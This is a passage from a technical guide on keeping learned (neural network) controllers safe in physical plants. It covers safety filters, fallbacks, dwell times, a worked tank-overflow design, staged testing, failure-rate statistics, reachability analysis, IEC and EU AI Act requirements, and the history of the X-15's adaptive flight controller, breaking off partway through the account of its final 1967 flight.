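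A fallback handles that kind of failure better, because the monitor can also switch to it when commands stop arriving or performance collapses. It suits plants with a simple manoeuvre that is nearly always safe, such as braking or climbing. In May 2016, a system of this type, monitoring a human pilot instead of a network, pulled an F-16 out of a dive after the pilot lost consciousness. The drawbacks are that switching can change the command abruptly and that the plant loses the learned controller's performance while the fallback runs.

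Many plants can use both, with a filter for routine corrections and a fallback for when the filter finds no safe command or its inputs look wrong. Designing a backup barrier function already includes most of the work of building the fallback, since the designer has to supply a trusted backup controller and show where it is safe. If engineers can't find such a controller, neither method can guarantee safety under actuator limits, and the learned component should get only as much authority as the baseline controller can overcome.

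## Setting the limits together on one plant

A real controller operates under all of these limits at once, and two limits that are sound separately can conflict. This section uses the tank that must not overflow as its example because it is simple enough to design in full. The numbers are illustrative and were chosen to show how one limit depends on another. A real tank would need its own.

The tank has an area of 10 m² and a rim at 5 metres. The inflow can reach 0.3 m³ per second, and the slow valve changes it by at most 0.002 m³ per second each second. The outflow is normally 0.1, but debris can cut it to 0.05. A supervisor chooses between two controllers that both aim for a level of 4 metres. If x is the deviation in metres and v is the speed at which the level is rising, they move the valve at these speeds:

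gentle: −(0.002x + 0.2v)

brisk: −(0.008x + 0.4v)

Deviations decay at a rate of 0.01 per second under the gentle controller and 0.02 per second under the brisk one. Both controllers command the valve's speed, so the inflow doesn't jump when one replaces the other. A network that has learned the pattern of downstream demand adds a correction to the inflow.

### From the rim inwards

Fuel depots already set tank limits by starting from the hazard. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), by Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, works down from the level at which fuel would escape. Each margin leaves room for the fuel that would enter at the maximum inflow during the response time. For a 20-metre tank filling at 1,200 m³ per hour, a trip that needs two minutes to stop the flow is set 8 cm below the escape level, and an alarm that allows five minutes to respond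 is set 20 cm below the trip.

The same approach gives the first rows of this design. Each row depends only on the plant, the two controllers and the rows above it, so the order matters.

| Limit | Illustrative value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Level of 5.00 m | The tank overflows |
| Independent trip | Level of 4.85 m | Its shut-off valve takes 5 seconds, in which full inflow adds 15 cm |
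| Fallback trigger | Predicted peak of 4.75 m | Leaves 5 cm for a one-second delay and 5 cm for sensor errors |
| Filter | Predicted peak of 4.65 m, α = 0.02 per second | Acts before the fallback, which then runs only if the filter fails |
| Learned correction | Within 0.02 m³/s, moving at most 0.0005 m³/s each second | Can't push the level up to the filter, and leaves the baseline most of the valve's speed |
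| Adaptation | At most 0.00002 m³/s each second | Ten times slower than the gentle controller |
| Dwell time | 60 seconds | The energy functions require 48 |

The predicted peak is the level the tank would reach if the fallback started shutting the valve at full speed now, with the outflow at its lowest. If r is the inflow minus 0.05, the peak is the current level plus 25r². At full inflow the water would rise another 1.56 metres, so the fallback has to take over at 3.19 metres. At an inflow of 0.1, it doesn't have to take over until 4.69 metres.

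The filter keeps h = 4.65 − (predicted peak) from falling too fast. The level rises at r/10, so the barrier condition becomes

valve speed ≤ 0.02h/(50r) − 0.002

When h reaches zero, the filter requires a valve speed of −0.002, which is the fastest the valve can close. A safe command therefore always exists, unlike with the simpler filter, which required this valve to close four times as fast as it could. The formula also gives the tank's highest steady level. With an inflow of 0.1 and the valve still, h must be at least 0.25, so that level is 4.34 metres.

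The level must stay below this ceiling even when the network's corrections coincide with ordinary disturbances. Under the gentle controller, a sudden halving of the outflow raises the level by 16 cm. With corrections limited to 0.02 m³ per second, the worst possible pattern adds another 13 cm, bringing the level to 4.30 metres. A limit of 0.03 m³ per second would bring it to 4.36 metres, and the network and the filter would then counteract each other.

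The adaptation limit caps how fast learning can change the network's output for the same input. If the output drifts at this limit, the gentle controller keeps the resulting change in level to 1 cm. Learning pauses whenever a limit, the filter or the fallback alters the command, so the network doesn't learn from commands the valve never received.

For the dwell time, suitable energy functions are x² + (x + 100v)² for the gentle loop and 2x² + 2(x + 50v)² for the brisk one. Neither is ever more than 2.62 times the other, and the slower one decays at a rate of 0.02 per second, so the usual formula gives a dwell time of 48 seconds. This is longer than necessary while both controllers work, because the function 3x² + (x + 100v)² falls under both, and the linear model therefore stays stable however fast they alternate. But the dwell time also has to cover the case where one controller doesn't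 work.

### When the dwell time protects the wrong controller

A dwell time also keeps a failing controller active for longer. During the 1.15-second dwell time in the first switching example, a deviation that grows exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per second becomes about 1.8 times as large.

The tank's one-minute dwell time is long enough to allow an overflow. Suppose the filter's software has crashed and a faulty brisk controller opens the valve at full speed when the level is at 4 metres and the outflow is at its lowest. After 60 seconds the level is 4.66 metres and the inflow is 0.22. If the fallback took over only then, the level would peak at 5.38 metres, and only the trip could prevent an overflow. A fallback that doesn't wait for the dwell time to end takes over after 39 seconds and keeps the level below the trip level.

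The switch to the fallback must therefore be exempt from the dwell time, which should delay only the return to the learned controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built this rule into a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its path. The learned controller gets control back only after 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery they found in simulations starting inside that region.

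Switching theory can allow the exemption. *Visual Tracking with Intermittent Visibility* (2024) defines an average *stable* dwell time, which counts only switches into stable modes and compares them with the time spent in those modes, so an unstable controller never has to stay active.

### How much time a failing controller may have

The exemption limits each failure but not how often failures happen, so a supervisor that keeps reconnecting a bad controller could still destabilise the plant. The designer therefore needs to know what share of the time the plant can tolerate being run by that controller.

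Rearranging the condition of Liu and colleagues from the discussion of dwell time gives the limit on that share, ρ:

ρ < (λs − ln(μ)/τa)/(λs + λu)

Here λs is the rate at which the energy falls under a working controller, λu is the rate at which it rises under a failing one, and μ and τa are as before. *Stability analysis of switched systems with stable and unstable subsystems* (Zhai et al., 2001) already included both a long enough average dwell time and a minimum ratio of stable to unstable time as conditions for linear systems.

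For the tank, λs is 0.02 per second and μ is 2.62. Suppose the deviation doubles every 69 seconds under the failing controller, so that λu is also 0.02 per second, and that the same μ applies to that controller's energy function.

| Average time between switches | Largest tolerable share for the failing controller |
|---|---|
| 60 s | 10% |
| 120 s | 30% |
| 300 s | 42% |
| Switches very rare | just under 50% |

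At 60 seconds, the switches themselves use up most of the stability that the working controller provides. In general the required dwell time rises steeply near the limit, as an example from Kundu and Chatterjee (2017), in *Stabilizing switching signals*, shows. Their system can tolerate a share of at most 56 per cent. The formula requires an average dwell time of 6.93 at a share of 50 per cent, and 34.5 at 55 per cent. (The paper prints 6.93 next to a share of 55 per cent, which appears to be a slip.)

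The theorem also allows a time T₀ in unstable modes beyond the long-run share. Like the chatter bound, T₀ affects the peak but not whether the system settles. On the tank, an extra 40 seconds raises the bound on the deviation by a factor of e^(0.8), or about 2.2.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) instead requires the stable modes to compensate for the unstable ones pair by pair, and gives an example of a stable system that spends more time in unstable modes than in stable ones.

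A lockout can enforce a limit on ρ. In the example above, the monitor detected the faulty controller after 39 seconds. If the supervisor then bars that controller for six minutes, its share of the time in control stays at about a tenth.

### Handovers that repeat

Even with the lockout, the tank can settle into a safe but useless cycle in which each handover follows the rules. The fallback shuts the valve, the level drops, the supervisor reconnects the faulty controller after six minutes, and the fallback has to take over again.

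Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched from unlatched monitors. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, while a latched one waits for a separate release condition, such as a human operator's decision. The tank can use both kinds of release. After the first two fallbacks in an hour, the gentle controller takes over at 4.1 metres, with the correction off for another 60 seconds. After the third, the brisk controller and the network stay off until an operator has looked for the cause.

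A plant with several fallbacks could also cycle among them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) ranks the fallbacks by their longest recovery time and allows a handover only to a faster one. With two fallbacks, this permits one handover between them per recovery. The paper also lets the learned controller return when the robot's state passes a test, instead of after a fixed wait. The ranking limits switches within a recovery but not the number of recoveries, so a network that keeps failing would still need a limit like the tank's.

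Their tests on a real robot show why a combination needs testing as a whole. The monitor predicted the robot's state half a second ahead. With either fallback alone, the robot stayed within a metre of its path, through 41 interventions by the slower fallback and 45 by the faster one. With handovers between the two, the robot exceeded the one-metre limit three times in 43 interventions. The team traced these violations to switching directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Predicting 0.75 seconds ahead prevented them in every configuration tested, but made the monitor intervene earlier.

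### When the filter can't get its way

Suppose a maintenance engineer, to reduce wear on the tank's valve, adds a software limit after the filter so that the valve can change the inflow by at most 0.001 m³/s each second. At a level of 4.09 metres and an inflow of 0.2 m³/s, the filter commands full closing speed and calculates a peak of 4.65 metres. But the valve now closes at half the speed used in that calculation, so with the lowest outflow the water would reach 5.21 metres. The fallback doesn't help if its commands pass through the same limit.

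The filter's calculation has to include the rate limit. For the tank, this means replacing 25r² with 50r² in the predicted peak, so that the filter orders full closing at 3.53 metres instead of 4.09. A less restrictive option is to limit only the opening speed, which prevents half of the valve wear and still lets the filter close the valve at full speed.

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, give a general version. Their filter chooses the rate of change of each command. If R is the actuator's rate limit, U its range and γ a constant, the rate must satisfy

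max(−R, −γ(u + U)) ≤ du/dt ≤ min(R, γ(U − u))

As u approaches the end of its range, the permitted rate in that direction shrinks to zero. A command within these bounds always exists, and the filter never exceeds them. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the filter can relax the safety conditions, which come from learned models, at a penalty. It therefore fully guarantees the actuator limits but only approximately guarantees the plant's safety.

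Two safety conditions can also contradict each other. Suppose a process engineer requires the level to stay at or above 4.2 metres, to protect a pump, and builds a second filter in the same way for the highest outflow. At 4.2 metres with an inflow of 0.095, the pump filter requires the valve to open at 0.002, but the overflow filter permits at most 0.0015, so no command satisfies both, even though the water is still 80 cm below the rim. With these numbers, the filters conflict only when the level is within about a centimetre of the pump's limit.

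The conflict comes from the two filters' opposite assumptions about the outflow. Checking every combination of level and inflow before installation would reveal it. With these numbers, the two limits must be at least 56 cm apart, so the lower one can be no higher than 4.09 metres. Raising α to 0.03 in both filters would also remove the conflict. For cases the check misses, the design must rank the constraints. Here the valve's physical limits come first, then the overflow condition, then the pump. The bound on the network's correction applies only to the network, so it never restricts the filter.

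### What caution costs

The highest steady level the tank can hold is 4.34 metres, which leaves 66 cm below the rim unused, or 13 per cent of its volume. The trip accounts for 15 cm, delays and sensor errors for 10 cm, and the gap between the filter and the fallback for 10 cm. The remaining 31 cm comes from not knowing the outflow. A reliable flow meter on the outlet would make that height usable without loosening any limit. Even if debris then halved the outflow with the tank at its new ceiling of 4.65 metres, the predicted peak would be 4.71 metres, below the fallback's trigger.

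Limits can also remove the reason for having a learned component. Jäger and colleagues measured their 2025 robot's average speed, in metres per second, on two simulated tracks. The last column shows the combined controller's speed gain over the fallback as a fraction of the learned controller's gain.

| Track | Fallback alone | Learned controller alone | Combined | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
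| Curved | 0.498 | 0.544 | 0.543 | 98% |
| Square | 0.490 | 0.730 | 0.492 | 1% |

The monitor hardly needed to intervene on the curved track, but sharp corners on the square track triggered the fallback, and the 12.45-second wait kept it running for long stretches. Some of the lost speed would have been unsafe to keep, since the learned controller strayed 1.4 metres from the path when it ran alone. But a standard steering method, regulated pure pursuit, averaged 0.949 on the same track and stayed within 0.73 metres of the path. Comparing a learned component only with its own fallback can therefore make it look more useful than it is.

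The later robot, which had two fallbacks and returned to the learned controller depending on its state, lost much less. On an urban test track it needed one intervention per run, each lasting no more than about a second, and stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. The learned controller and the track were also different, so the improvement isn't due to the new switching rules alone.

Vamsi and colleagues also found that the loss in performance depends on the task. On a benchmark with simple dynamics, their filter kept within the actuator limits in every episode but reached the goal in only 71 per cent. A jointly trained alternative reached the goal in 89 per cent but kept within the limits in only 53 per cent. In simulated racing at 4 metres per second, the planner alone finished 168 of 200 runs, stalled in 20, and crashed or left the track in 12. With the filter, it finished 169, stalled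 in 31, and never crashed or left the track.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest four measurements for comparing such systems: how long the safety mechanism is in control, how much it changes the command, whether it acts only near the boundary, and how large the safe set is. For the tank, engineers should record these separately for each limit. They can then replay the same days in simulation, loosening one limit at a time, to see which limit reduces the network's benefit most. If the benefit is still close to zero with the loosest limits the hazard analysis allows, the baseline controller should run the tank alone.

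## Testing the constrained controller and getting it approved

The limits on the overflow tank came from calculations that assume a certain valve speed, outflow and delay. Before the network influences a real valve, engineers have to check those assumptions, and a regulator, an insurer or the plant's own safety department usually has to accept the evidence. Engineers do the checking in stages and give the network more influence at each one.

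### From simulation to the running plant

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to start on test equipment, where crude models let them repeat tests quickly, and then move to more realistic systems before trying anything in production. The table applies that order to the tank and adds the later stages. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the network can affect | Pass | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
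| Simulation | A simulated tank | With worst-case corrections, the level stays below 4.85 m with the filter off, and below 5 m with the fallback off too | Any run above those levels, or any result that contradicts a proof |
| Hardware in the loop | The real control computer and valve drive, connected to a simulated tank | The fallback's command reaches the valve within one second in 300 runs with injected faults | One late or missing command |
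| Shadow running | Nothing | 1,000 hours of live data, including a storm, with all inputs inside the training range | Inputs unlike the training data, or corrections that the filter would often have changed |
| Advice | Operators' decisions | Operators do better with the advice than without it, and reject all 30 wrong recommendations planted in simulator sessions | Operators approve advice without checking it |
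| Limited authority | The valve, within 0.005, then 0.01, then 0.02 m³/s | 3,000 hours at each limit without a correction that the filter has to change | A fallback caused by the network, or a larger swing in level than calculated |

The hardware stage mainly tests timing. The fallback's trigger allows for a one-second delay, and only tests on the real computer and valve drive can show whether that is enough. If 300 runs produce no late command, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 runs would produce one.

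In shadow running, the network receives live data and computes corrections, but they are not applied. This exposes faulty sensors, gaps in the data and conditions missing from the training set. It also shows how often the monitor raises false alarms, which CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to compare with the number of real faults. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks will raise about 32 a year. If the network malfunctions only once a year, nearly every alarm will be false, and operators will soon assume that all of them are.

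Shadow running can't show whether the loop will be stable, because the network's corrections don't affect its input data. In the computer-controlled heated tank, for example, the baseline gain of 0.4 halves any deviation each minute. If the network's correction amounts to an extra gain of 1.6, a deviation of 0.1 degrees in shadow running leads to a proposed correction of 0.16, which looks modest. Once connected, the network would bring the total gain to 2 and multiply each deviation by −1.1 per minute, making the loop unstable.

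Whether a gradual increase in authority gives warning of this instability depends on what the engineers increase. If they apply a quarter of the correction, then half, then three-quarters, the factor per minute goes from 0.5 to 0.1, −0.3 and −0.7. Since it falls by 0.4 at each step, they can predict that it will reach −1.1, which is unstable, before they apply the full correction. If they clamp the correction instead, the controller applies the full gain to small deviations from the first day. With a clamp of 0.1 degrees per minute, the temperature alternates between 0.07 degrees above the set point and 0.07 below, which is easy to mistake for sensor noise. A clamp ten times wider makes the swing ten times larger, so engineers should look for small, regular oscillations before each time they widen the clamp.

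### How many hours would be enough

A long run without trouble is weaker evidence than it seems. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, so

λT = ln 20 ≈ 3

Showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour requires running the controller for about 3 million hours without a failure. That is 342 years on one plant, or about three and a half years on a hundred identical plants. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 4.7 million hours. A year without failure on a single plant shows only that the rate is below 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure every four months.

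Even these figures assume that test conditions match service conditions, that someone notices every failure, and that the controller doesn't change. Simulation can cover 3 million hours in a few months if it runs a thousand times faster than real time, but those hours are evidence only about the simulation model. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of hundreds of billions of test hours for neural controllers in aerospace.

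Dividing the safety claim between the network and a limiter makes it far easier to test. Suppose the network runs for 3,000 hours without an unsafe command, and the limiter stops all of 3,000 unsafe commands injected on a test rig. We can then be 95 per cent confident that the network issues unsafe commands at a rate of at most 10⁻³ per hour, and equally confident that the limiter misses at most 1 in 1,000. If the two fail independently, unsafe commands get through at a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per hour, with a combined confidence of about 90 per cent. These tests take four months of operation and some weeks on a rig. Showing the same rate through operation alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take 342 years.

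The weak point is the assumption that the limiter fails independently of the controller. If 1 per cent of the unsafe commands come from a faulty sensor that the limiter also uses, the combined rate could be 10⁻⁵, ten times the target. More testing of the limiter on its own wouldn't reveal this.

### Proving the limiter instead of the network

A limiter is usually simple enough for a proof, which can do more than reduce the test hours. The proof typically uses a safe set like the one for the tank with the slow valve. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) call this a controlled invariant set in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*. Engineers still need the hardware tests because the proof uses the model's value for the valve's speed.

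Rowanhill and colleagues examined whether such a proof could satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. These criteria assume that engineers can verify the control function directly. In the two relevant parts, they found only two criteria for which the listed methods were impractical for a complex network. These were criterion 14.3.3, which requires evaluating the software to eliminate hazardous events, and criterion 15.2.3, which requires a plan for verifying every function.

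For these they wrote a structured argument about a safety filter based on barrier conditions. It claims that every command passes through the filter, and that the filter can always satisfy the conditions again at the next step. Each part of the argument needs its own evidence:

- for the constraints, a written specification, peer review and the authority's signature
- for the aircraft model, comparison with a more detailed simulation
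- for disturbances, a table of limits checked against standards and by experts
- for the barrier functions, the derivation, a review of it, and an analysis of corner cases.

They also require a mathematical analysis showing that the filter can satisfy all the barrier conditions at the same time, a check that the tank's overflow and pump filters failed.

Under 14.3.3, the argument covers only the hazards that the filter constrains, though Rowanhill and colleagues list no limitation for it under 15.2.3. They still classify the network as safety-critical, along with everything else except the data recorder, so it needs ordinary testing on representative scenarios. The argument allows the network to keep learning in flight because it doesn't rely on the network's behaviour. It is a proposed route to approval, and the study doesn't report any aircraft that has used it.

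### Checking the network in closed loop

Adding a limiter doesn't show that the network controls the plant well, and some systems have no suitable limiter. Engineers can use reachability analysis to try to prove that the network itself keeps the plant safe. The software starts with a set of states and computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the plant can reach one step later. It repeats this up to some final time. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe up to that time from every state in the starting set.

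The sets are hard to keep small. Suppose the heated tank's deviation y lies between −1 and 1 degrees and the network behaves like a gain of 0.4. The next deviation then lies within 0.5 degrees of zero. Software that bounds the plant and the network separately adds the bound of 0.9 on 0.9y to the bound of 0.4 on the command and gets 1.3. After ten steps its bound is nearly 14 degrees, while the true deviation is below a thousandth of a degree.

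One remedy is to use linear bounds to track how the command depends on the state throughout the calculation. For example, a ReLU unit whose input z lies between −1 and 1 has an output no higher than (z + 1)/2. The other remedy is to split the starting set. With ten equal pieces, the bound of 1.3 falls to 0.58, even if the software still treats the plant and network separately. For a ReLU unit, splitting at z = 0 makes the bounds exact. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one leading tool combines the two remedies, splitting only the regions where its bounds are too loose to settle the question.

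The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Ten pieces per variable means a trillion pieces for a plant with 12 variables, so tools have to choose their splits carefully. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, split both the network's units and the plant's nonlinear functions, and process many pieces in parallel on graphics processors. Their test systems include one with 12 state variables. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but still call scalability "the central obstacle".

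*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), from an annual comparison of tools, gives a sense of the usual scale of these analyses. It describes four tools applied to the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. In one benchmark, a car controlled by a network with five layers of 20 neurons must keep its distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes. The model has six state variables, and the network acts every tenth of a second. Another network, with one layer of 500 neurons, steers a vehicle for 10 seconds from a starting square 0.05 units on each side. Covering a 10-by-10 area with squares of that size would take 40,000 separate analyses, even at a single speed and heading.

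The results also depend on how the tool represents time. One of the four tools, immrax, treats the network as acting continuously, although real controllers update at intervals. Akinwande and colleagues use a model that advances in fixed time steps. For the unstable plant dx/dt = x, a model with steps of a tenth of a second shows a deviation growing by a factor of 6.7 in two seconds, while the exact factor is 7.4. Unless the analysis includes that error as a disturbance, its proof applies to a slightly less unstable plant than the real one.

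Reachability analysis is therefore useful for small frozen networks over short manoeuvres, and for finding starting states that cause trouble. Engineers have to repeat it after every retraining.

### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for process plants. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level allows a tenth as many. For a function needed at most once a year, which should be true of the tank's trip, SIL 1 allows failure on 1 to 10 per cent of demands.

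Under IEC 61511, designers also may not assume that the ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, unless that system itself meets the standard. This limit applies to a network in the control system, however good its record. A trip that works nine times out of ten would then bring the rate down to once in 1,000,000 hours. The network could also fail more often than once in 100,000 hours, and showing that it doesn't takes 300,000 hours without a failure.

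Neither standard was written for neural networks, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The overflow tank belongs to the second group, where existing standards work best because the safety function contains no AI.

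That document is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. A series of specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to follow it. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as having the same scope. ISO/IEC registered the part containing the requirements as a project in May 2024. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. For now, an engineer who wants a network inside the safety function itself has little to certify it against.

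### Guidance for industrial operators

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical plants. Its main recommendations to operators include using AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions, and installing fail-safe mechanisms (NSA, 2025). The guidance has no legal force of its own.

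It also tells operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. For the tank, the network's correction could switch off when a reading is more than five seconds old, when two level sensors differ by 5 centimetres, or when the filter has acted twice in a day. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, partly because the models can produce plausible but false information.

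The advice on human oversight is hard to apply to fast loops. When the faulty brisk controller opened the tank's valve, the fallback had to act within 39 seconds, and the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u can become unrecoverable in 0.69 seconds. CISA and ASD's ACSC acknowledge that problems can escalate before operators notice them. People can sensibly approve new set points, wider limits and a return to service after a fallback, but the emergency response has to be automatic. Operators also need regular practice without the network, or they may lose the skills to take over when it is off.

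### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and robustness. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery has its own regulation, which will include equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028.

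The same amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only to optimise performance or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception matters for learned controllers because a network meant only to save energy can still open a valve too far.

The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page suggest that independent protection affects whether an AI system counts as a safety component. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network counts as one, but a system that forecasts electricity demand doesn't, because other systems handle the core safety functions. By that reasoning, a learned controller behind a conventional limiter and an independent trip would probably fall outside the high-risk class, but the amended text doesn't specify whether to judge a failure with the plant's other protections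 in place. The examples also come from draft guidelines, whose consultation closed on 23 June 2026, before the amendment was adopted. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that, under the draft, a system is high-risk only if its operator is an officially designated critical entity, so the same controller could be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another.

Companies that must comply lack most of the standards meant to help them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

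### When a changed controller needs new approval

If a network is retrained every month, each version runs for at most about 730 hours. Running that long without a failure supports an upper bound on the failure rate of one failure every ten days. Approval based on the network's operating record must therefore start again with each version, but approval based on the limiter largely remains valid.

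| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Parameters adapt within the approved set and speed | Nothing, if the logs confirm that the limits held |
| Retrained network with the same inputs, limits and plant | Simulation and shadow running, then a return to the lowest authority |
| Retrained network whose approval depends on its slope | The same, plus a check of every slope |
| Retrained network whose approval depends on reachability | The same, plus the whole analysis |
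| Wider output limit, faster adaptation or new filter settings | The proof and every stage after it |
| New valve, sensor, control computer or process | The plant model, the proof and every stage after it |

For a controller that adapts continuously, the reviewer approves a range of parameter values and a limit on how fast they can change, instead of one set of values. Replacing a network with a larger one may require new timing tests even if the outputs barely change, because slower computation adds delay.

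EU law makes a similar distinction. A high-risk system already on the market before the requirements apply does not have to meet them, including the conformity assessment, unless its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) of the Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and documented them in the first one. A documented projection set and speed cap seem a natural way to specify such changes, though no court or regulator has yet confirmed that reading.

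### A reviewer's checklist

A missing answer to any of the first six questions is reason enough to keep the network at the advice stage.

1. Which hazards does each limit cover, and which hazards does no limit cover?
2. Who measured the actuator speeds, delays and sensor errors used in the proofs, and when?
3. Does a safe command always exist within the actuator's limits when every constraint is active?
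4. Do the network and the limiter share a sensor, a computer or a power supply?
5. Can the fallback take over without waiting for a dwell time, and how often do operators test it?
6. What reaches the actuator if the network's command is late, missing or not a number?
7. For each claimed failure rate, how many hours support it, under what conditions, and with which version of the network?
8. For each reachability result, what were the starting set, the time horizon and the assumed disturbances?
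9. Which thresholds return the plant to non-AI control, and who can switch the network off?
10. Does learning stop when a limit, the filter or the fallback changes the command?
11. Which changes can the engineers make without a new review, and where is that written down?
12. How much better is the plant with the network than with a well-tuned conventional controller?

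## What flight tests and accidents have shown

The X-15 programme allowed a rare comparison of adaptive and conventional controllers on matching vehicles. Between 1959 and 1968, NASA and the US Air Force made 199 flights with three X-15 rocket planes. Two had conventional dampers with pilot-selected gains. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, which flew 65 times. On the last of those flights, the aircraft broke up and its pilot died.

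### Adapting to the edge of oscillation

A B-52 bomber carried each X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The rocket plane then climbed, sometimes above nearly all of the atmosphere, and glided down to land about 12 minutes after release. The force a control surface produces depends on dynamic pressure, which rises with air density and the square of speed. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the dynamic pressure on the X-15-3 ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A gain high enough to damp the aircraft's motion in very thin air would make it oscillate in thick air.

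The X-15-3's controller, the Honeywell MH-96, dealt with this without measuring the air. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, which passed through a reference model with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. A variable gain multiplied the difference between the model's rate and the measured rate, and the result moved the control surfaces. The controller kept this gain near the level at which the loop began to oscillate slightly. A filter isolated the frequency where the oscillation was expected, and a circuit compared the oscillation's size with a fixed threshold. Motors turned the gain up when the oscillation was below the threshold and down when it was above. If thinner air halved the effect of the surfaces, the gain would double and the response would stay the same.

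Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the MH-96's intended gain margin as nearly zero. The system's upper and lower gain limits were the same throughout the flight. The upper limit suited the edge of space but was far above the stable value at lower altitudes. During descent, stability therefore depended on the gain changer reducing the gain in time.

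Before the first flight, engineers connected the real electronics and actuators to a simulator. The gain rose to its maximum at high altitude and became too high as the simulated air thickened. Slack in the control linkage hid the resulting oscillation until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack, and then the pilot's stick shook. The engineers slowed the servos to match the surface actuators' maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, and made the gain changer react faster. They also added a filter to keep the controller from exciting vibrations in the tail, but the filter's lag caused new oscillations, so they lowered both gain limits.

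### What the first 64 flights showed

The system was reliable. In 65 flights, only two persistent failures affected its performance, and the pilot noticed just one of them. Technicians found eight other failed components during maintenance.

The gain changer was less accurate than its designers had hoped. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all produced some signals at the frequency the filter detected, which pushed the gain below its intended value. Slack in the linkage sometimes left the gain too high. Thompson and Welsh call operation away from the intended gain "the rule rather than the exception". Pilots seldom noticed, because even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling.

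Pilots rated the X-15-3, with its adaptive control system, about the same as the other two aircraft, which had conventional dampers, except at low dynamic pressure. In thicker air, the conventional dampers gave a damping ratio of at least 0.3 and the adaptive system held it at 0.5, but pilots couldn't tell the difference. During re-entry, the adaptive system's higher gain damped out oscillations before the deceleration built up, while the other aircraft were often still oscillating when deceleration began.

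In the NASA report, one pilot calls the X-15-3 "vastly superior" in ballistic flight and re-entry. But most of the reasons listed, such as automatic attitude hold and a single stick for both the control surfaces and the small steering rockets, do not depend on adaptation. Thompson and Welsh point out that a fixed-gain system can also include rate command and hold modes. Of the listed advantages, only the stronger damping clearly came from the adaptive gain, and they suggest a few fixed or scheduled gains might have provided it too.

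The strongest evidence for adaptation came from the simulator. Engineers changed the simulated aircraft's aerodynamics until a pilot could not fly it without help, and the MH-96 adaptive controller still gave acceptable handling.

On two flights, the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The aircraft used the two halves of its horizontal tail for both pitch and roll, moving them together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll. When a pitch command used all the speed the actuators had, none was left for roll. In the incident for which NASA printed the record, the pilot's pitch command was modest, but the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the stable value.

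The gain changer should have detected the resulting oscillation, but it didn't because large signals saturated its electronics. For example, if the circuit can carry signals between −1 and 1 volt, a command of 0.5 volts with a 0.2-volt oscillation added to it passes through, and the filter detects the oscillation. If the command rises to 1.5 volts, the output stays at 1 volt and no longer contains the oscillation. The motors then turn the gain up, which makes the real oscillation worse.

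### The flight of 15 November 1967

The last flight was meant to reach 250,000 feet. One minute after release, an electric motor in a wing-tip experiment began arcing. The electrical noise lasted nearly three minutes and drove the adaptive gains down.

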